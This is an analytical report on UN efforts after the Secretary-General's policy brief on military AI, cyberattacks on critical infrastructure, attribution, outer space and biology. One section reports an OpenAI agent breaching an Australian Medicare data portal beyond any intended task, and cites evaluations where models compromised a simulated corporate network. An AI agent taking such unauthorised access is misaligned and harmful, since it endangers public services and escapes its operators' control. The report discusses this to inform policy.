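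At the Geneva meeting on 15 to 17 June 2026, experts described how armies use AI, and many participants worried that faster decisions would leave less time for human judgement and make accidental escalation more likely. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. Participants reached no consensus, and Klare reported that Russia's representative was "adamantly opposed" to binding measures, but they largely agreed that more consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that states use the following months to think about next steps for the Assembly's autumn session.

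By then, three years after the brief, the Assembly had two resolutions, a report and a meeting, but had agreed on no norms beyond the statement that existing law applies. Bruun and colleagues see the meeting as a possible step towards the dedicated process that Guterres wanted. That is reasonable, but governments can keep taking such steps for a long time without reaching agreement. The expert group on autonomous weapons has met since 2017, and there is still no treaty of the kind Guterres wants.

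### UNIDIR's centre and forum

UNIDIR moved faster than the Assembly in 2026, opening a Center of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security that summer with money from Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). In October it announced that the centre would launch a forum on military AI on the 22nd, for participants from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Three REAIM summits had already taken place, although the article calls this the first international forum for key players on the issue. The centre is more plausibly new, as the UN's first permanent platform on AI, peace and security.

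Two of the five donors had voted against a three-day meeting less than a year before the funding. They were probably willing to contribute because a research institute can't bind anyone. Russia and the United States can pay for studies and send experts without accepting that the UN should make rules. That limits what the centre can achieve, but it also gives the institute some support from all five permanent members of the Security Council, which the Assembly lacks.

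Its director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do but clearer about a related project to produce voluntary guidelines for responsible behaviour by the defence industry. He said design decisions determine whether a military system can operate within the law. The project fills a gap in the brief's approach, because a strategy or norm addressed only to governments may come too late to affect how a private company builds its product. However, companies may not follow voluntary guidelines when a large contract depends on ignoring them.

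### AI in counter-terrorism

There is little sign that governments have begun to write the global framework Guterres wanted for their use of AI against terrorism. None of the military AI initiatives that states listed for the UN in 2025 would provide that framework.

The closest thing to binding rules is regional, and it has large gaps. The European Union's AI Act restricts police use of live face recognition in public places, but allows it to prevent a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. The Act does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for national security. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, also lets governments exclude activities that protect their national security interests. An intelligence agency that uses AI to search travel records for suspects may therefore be exempt from both, even though such work is central to Guterres's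 concerns.

When governments do discuss AI and terrorism, they mostly discuss the use of AI by terrorists. Several told the UN in 2025 that they feared the spread of military AI to armed groups, and the REAIM Blueprint calls for controls to keep it from "irresponsible actors". UNIDIR's new centre has a project on misuse by armed groups, which Geiss said were already using AI for planning, operations and logistics. These efforts are worthwhile, but they don't protect a traveller whom a government's software has wrongly flagged as a terrorist. Governments have an obvious reason to prefer discussing terrorists' AI, since that means restraining others rather than themselves.

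The UN's division of labour makes the gap worse. The scientific panel and the global dialogue on AI deal only with non-military uses, while the Assembly's disarmament committee deals with military ones. UNODA counts counter-terrorism operations and border security among the military and security uses of AI, so the disarmament talks could cover soldiers' use of AI against terrorists. Police forces and civilian intelligence agencies fit better in the dialogue, which is mainly concerned with development and cooperation. A framework like the one Guterres requested would have to apply to the armed forces, police and intelligence agencies alike, and it would be worth little unless someone outside them checked how they use the technology.

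## Protecting critical infrastructure, outer space and biology

Guterres's recommendations on cyberspace added to rules that governments had already accepted. In 2015 a UN expert group recommended eleven voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour, and the General Assembly called on every state to be guided by them. Under one norm, states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that breaches their obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure, such as power, water, hospitals and communications, or stops it from serving the public. Under other norms, states should protect their own infrastructure, help a state that asks for assistance during an attack, and not knowingly let anyone use their territory for unlawful cyber operations.

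Guterres wanted to add the "off-limits" declaration and the accountability mechanism.

### What an "off-limits" declaration would add

| Question | Existing norm on attacks | Guterres's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Who should refrain? | States | States and everyone else |
| From what? | Intentional damage or disruption that breaches international law | "Malicious cyberactivity", which he doesn't define |
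| What does it protect? | Whatever each state designates as critical | Infrastructure essential to public services and society |
| Who checks? | Nobody | An independent mechanism, for states only |

The biggest difference is that the existing norm rules out only attacks that international law already forbids. In war, humanitarian law allows attacks on military objectives, which can include a power station that supplies an army base. An army that shut down the station with a cyberattack might therefore comply with the norm. Guterres's wording has no exception for lawful attacks, although a government could argue that a lawful military operation isn't "malicious".

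An absolute ban on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure could backfire. If an army may lawfully bomb a power station but not hack it, the army will probably bomb it, which does more lasting damage and can kill the people who work there. A sensible declaration might therefore ban all such cyberattacks in peacetime and let humanitarian law govern them in war.

Extending the rule to non-state actors adds less than it seems to. The criminals who attacked Ireland's health service with ransomware in 2021 were already breaking the law, and a UN declaration would not have deterred them. It might have put more pressure on any government that sheltered them, but the norm on the use of a state's territory already creates some of that pressure.

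The idea also predates the New Agenda. The Swiss campaign group ICT4Peace (2026) lists among its past proposals a 2019 call for governments to publicly commit not to conduct offensive cyber operations against civilian critical infrastructure.

### What the working group agreed

When the brief came out, the main UN forum on cyber security was a working group open to all states, which met from 2021 to 2025. Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), in *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*, counted 3,210 statements by states over its eleven sessions. Meanwhile, attackers hit governments or digital infrastructure in Albania, Costa Rica, Malawi, Vanuatu and elsewhere, according to UNIDIR's *Existing and potential threats* (2026).

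The United Nations' open-ended working group adopted its conclusions by consensus on 11 July 2025. In the *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), states expressed "serious concern" about attacks on critical infrastructure and repeated the existing norms, but did not declare anything off-limits. They also confirmed that each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical, and that the norms do not prohibit anything international law allows.

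The final text was less specific about critical sectors than the group's 2024 report, which had named health, energy, water, finance, aviation and shipping. Negotiators cut that list, and El Salvador objected to the cut in the United Nations' *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025). A list would have made it harder for an attacker to argue that a water company was a legitimate target because its government had never designated it as critical. But some governments may not want to tell their enemies which systems they value most.

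The most practical result was a directory of national contacts, launched in May 2024, so that a government under attack can quickly reach the right officials abroad. UN staff test it with a message every six months. A checklist to help states carry out the norms was still unfinished when the group closed.

The report devotes one paragraph to AI and quantum computing. States agreed that AI creates both weaknesses and defences, and that large language models have "reduced barriers to entry" for attackers, including through AI-generated malware. They wanted AI systems and their training data to be secure, but made no recommendation specific to AI. Cuba disputed the paragraph's premise that technologies are neutral. Russia objected to attempts to "split" the subject into separate topics such as AI, ransomware and undersea cables, saying this would widen the technological gap between states. This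 objection is weak because hospitals in poor countries need protection from ransomware as much as hospitals elsewhere.

States disagreed mostly about whether to implement the existing norms or write new ones. Russia, China and nine other states said in a joint statement that the report did too little on new norms and binding obligations, and Russia wants a universal convention. Israel saw no need for a new binding instrument. Dominioni and Persi Paoli conclude that this split limited how ambitious the group could be.

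States also disagreed about humanitarian law, which matters for any off-limits rule because it protects hospitals in wartime. Cuba and Nicaragua opposed attempts to "force" its application to cyberspace, which Cuba said would tacitly accept the possibility of armed conflict there. However, states had already agreed in 2021 that recalling humanitarian principles does not legitimise conflict. Australia, Brazil and Switzerland wanted the report to cover humanitarian law in more detail. Only 37 governments had published a detailed position on how international law applies in cyberspace by October 2026, according to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026).

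### The Global Mechanism

The working group's main legacy is a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, which the General Assembly endorsed in resolution 80/16. Governments had argued for years over its design. France wanted a programme of plenary meetings and working groups, Russia wanted a permanent version of the existing group, and China later suggested a hybrid, according to interface's *The new United Nations mechanism on cybersecurity*.

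Each year the Mechanism holds one week of plenary meetings and one week of thematic meetings. It can hear experts, set up temporary groups and consider draft recommendations. It decides by consensus. Its founding terms give it no power to investigate an attack or name the state responsible. Companies and campaign groups can attend if no state objects.

States spent most of the UN Global Mechanism's first year organising it. In March 2026 Russia disputed how the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, was nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. At the first plenary, held from 20 to 24 July, states adopted an agenda and López confirmed the diplomats who would run two thematic groups, one on new threats to critical infrastructure and one on helping countries protect it, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context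 of International Security*. Nicaragua and Venezuela were among the states that wanted these appointments to require every member's consent. Russia again pressed for binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026).

Kiribati gave the plenary a good reason to act quickly. Its capital had received its first undersea cable only the year before, and its representative said that damage to the cable would "sever" government services rather than degrade them, according to a United Nations transcript. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* reasonably argues that permanence "resolves less than it promises". The thematic groups were due to meet for the first time on 7 December 2026, so by early December the Mechanism had discussed threats to infrastructure but had not adopted any new protection.

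### Who wanted an accountability mechanism

Proposals for some kind of accountability body predate the brief. Meyer (2020) reports in *ICT4Peace Proposed States Cyber Peer Review Mechanism* that Mexico had proposed a review or reporting mechanism to monitor how states carry out the norms. Meyer, a former Canadian diplomat, wanted a more demanding mechanism in which states would review each other's foreign cyber operations. *Accountability in cyberspace* (Pawlak, 2024) includes a new UN mechanism among three options for an accountability system.

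None of these ideas reached the working group's conclusions. The final report lists many proposals that lacked full support, but an independent accountability body isn't among them. None of the 19 statements that governments and groups of states filed on the report mentions the body Guterres recommended. Niger came closest, asking for firmer guidelines on attributing attacks and on remedies for victim states. Malta spoke of "mutual accountability" without proposing a body to enforce it. ICT4Peace's *The Weaponisation of Cyberspace and a New “Global Mechanism” at the UN* describes an "accountability deficit" in the result.

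It's hard to name the states that blocked Guterres's mechanism because there is no sign that any government forced a decision on it. Some states' positions suggest likely opponents. Russia insisted that the process stay strictly between governments and complained of "unsubstantiated accusations against distinct States". Iran called any departure from consensus unacceptable. The United States rejected even the report's references to the UN's development goals as "soft global governance", so it would probably dislike a body that judged its intelligence agencies.

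### Why attribution is difficult

To attribute a cyberattack to a state, investigators have to trace it to particular computers, work out who was using them, and show that a state was behind those people. Attackers often work through hijacked computers in other countries. A workshop summary from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem lists other obstacles, including private contractors, decoys and code that activates long after a break-in. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained false clues pointing to North Korea, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

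Even if investigators identify the hackers, they must still establish whether a state is legally responsible. A state is generally responsible for a private group's attack only if it instructed, directed or controlled the group, so tolerating the group is not enough. A government may also know who was responsible but be unable to prove it in public, because its evidence came from a spy or from its own secret access to the attacker's network.

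At present, governments make accusations alone or with allies. *Australia and partners need a new and imaginative agenda* (Priyandita and Hogeveen, 2025) notes that in the month the working group finished, NATO condemned Russian cyberattacks on its members and Britain imposed sanctions on Russia's military intelligence agency. Countries without large intelligence services have to take such claims on trust or ignore them, so they would gain most from an independent body. States with strong intelligence services would gain less and would have to share secrets to make it work, while states that expect to be accused have a reason to oppose it.

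*The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, a report from GCSP, a Geneva security institute, found that European and Chinese experts agreed that states must substantiate their accusations about cyber operations. They differed over how strict the standard of proof should be, especially before a state retaliates. A low standard risks punishing the wrong country, but a very high one would let almost every attacker escape.

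Chemical weapons offer an encouraging precedent. In 2018, over Russia's opposition, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention voted by 82 to 24 to let its inspectorate identify who had used such weapons in Syria. Cyber investigators would have a harder job because digital traces are easier to fake than chemical ones. The more immediate obstacle is that a single state can stop the Global Mechanism from creating anything similar, whereas the chemical weapons body could decide by vote.

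### AI agents and the word "malicious"

AI has become much more dangerous in this field since the working group finished. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. The network had no active defenders. At the July 2026 plenary, states including France, Japan and Brazil worried that AI finds weaknesses automatically and helps attackers with few resources.

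Guterres's wording easily covers a criminal or a spy agency that uses such a model against a hospital, but it works less well when an AI system breaks in without anyone intending it to. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

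The brief does not address such a case, so this is an interpretation of its wording, not an agreed UN position. "Malicious" normally implies an intent to do harm, so if nobody at OpenAI intended the breach, the company was not acting maliciously. The agent itself is hard to count as a "non-State actor", since that term refers to people and organisations. The declaration would then not cover the incident, even though a health insurance system is plainly essential to a public service. The existing norms would not help much either, because they depend on what a state intends or knows.

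Governments could fix this by judging the activity instead of the motive. They would consider whether the owner had authorised the access and whether the operator had taken reasonable care to prevent unauthorised access. This would also remove the excuse that an AI agent had supposedly exceeded its instructions, which governments could use to deny involvement. States at the plenary described governments using proxies for the same purpose. However, a rule against all unauthorised access would also catch researchers who probe systems to report their flaws, so it would need an exception for them.

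A duty to report accidents might be more useful than any declaration. The Australian government did not learn of the Medicare breach until September, about three months after it happened. A company's logs would probably be the best evidence of what its agent did, but neither the voluntary norms nor Guterres's recommendations require a company to hand them over.

### Outer space

Guterres's plan for outer space starts with norms and leaves a treaty for later, drawing on two rival approaches. Russia and China have promoted a draft treaty against placing weapons in space since 2008. The United States objected that the draft had no means of verification and did not ban ground-launched missiles that destroy satellites, which Russia and China both went on to develop. Britain and other Western states preferred to start with norms on behaviour, partly because space weapons are hard to define. For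 example, a satellite that can grab and repair another satellite can also disable it.

The Western approach had some early success. In 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, and the General Assembly called on other states to do the same by 155 votes to 9. But a UN working group on norms ended without an agreed report in 2023, weeks after the brief. An expert group on a possible treaty agreed on a report in 2024. That year Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the existing ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

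The Assembly then merged the two tracks into one working group for 2025 to 2028. This fits Guterres's plan, since the same diplomats can now discuss norms and a treaty together, but it also lets each camp delay work on the subject the other prefers. At the end of 2026 the group was halfway through its term, and the treaty negotiations he asked for had not begun.

Attackers can disable a space system by hacking its equipment on the ground. Just before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, hackers knocked out thousands of modems that connected customers across Europe to a satellite network. The cyber working group's report covers this danger briefly, with a call to secure satellite communications and undersea cables, so a satellite operator may have to follow two UN processes to learn what states expect of each other.

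### Biology

The first task in biology is to identify new risks and prepare for the release of dangerous organisms, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. In a footnote to the brief, Guterres defined the risks broadly to include disinformation, refusal to share vaccines, and "guarding intellectual property at the expense of human lives". Many poorer countries would agree with that last example, but governments with large drug industries tend to think companies would not develop vaccines without patents.

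The same dispute slowed the main agreement on preparedness, the pandemic agreement that members of the World Health Organization adopted in May 2025. Members left the hardest issue, how countries that share samples of dangerous pathogens will get access to the vaccines and medicines that companies make from them, for a later annex. The agreement came out of the Covid-19 pandemic, and negotiations began before the brief, so Guterres can claim little credit for it.

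Deliberate release falls under the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. The United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose commercial secrets. Supporters of inspections reply that a ban nobody checks depends too heavily on trust. Both sides have a point, because much of the equipment that could produce a weapon also produces vaccines. In 2022 the parties set up a working group to consider ways to strengthen the convention, including possible verification measures, but the treaty still had no inspection system in 2026. The next review conference is due by 2027.

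The other task concerns military technologies that enhance or degrade human abilities. Enhancement could range from drugs that keep pilots awake to implants that connect a soldier's brain to a computer. Guterres wanted norms, research guidelines and more openness about defence planning. Armies have a legitimate interest in keeping tired soldiers alert, but a soldier may find it hard to refuse a treatment that a commander recommends, and an implant is much harder to remove than ordinary equipment. Governments have shown little interest in such norms and left them out of the Pact for the Future.

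States could deal with part of the problem as they have under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2021, before the brief was published, the treaty's parties decided by 85 votes to 10 that police may not spray chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as the opioids that killed more than 100 hostages in a Moscow theatre in 2002. The decision covers only chemicals released into the air for law enforcement, so it would not restrict a device that impaired a soldier's brain by other means.
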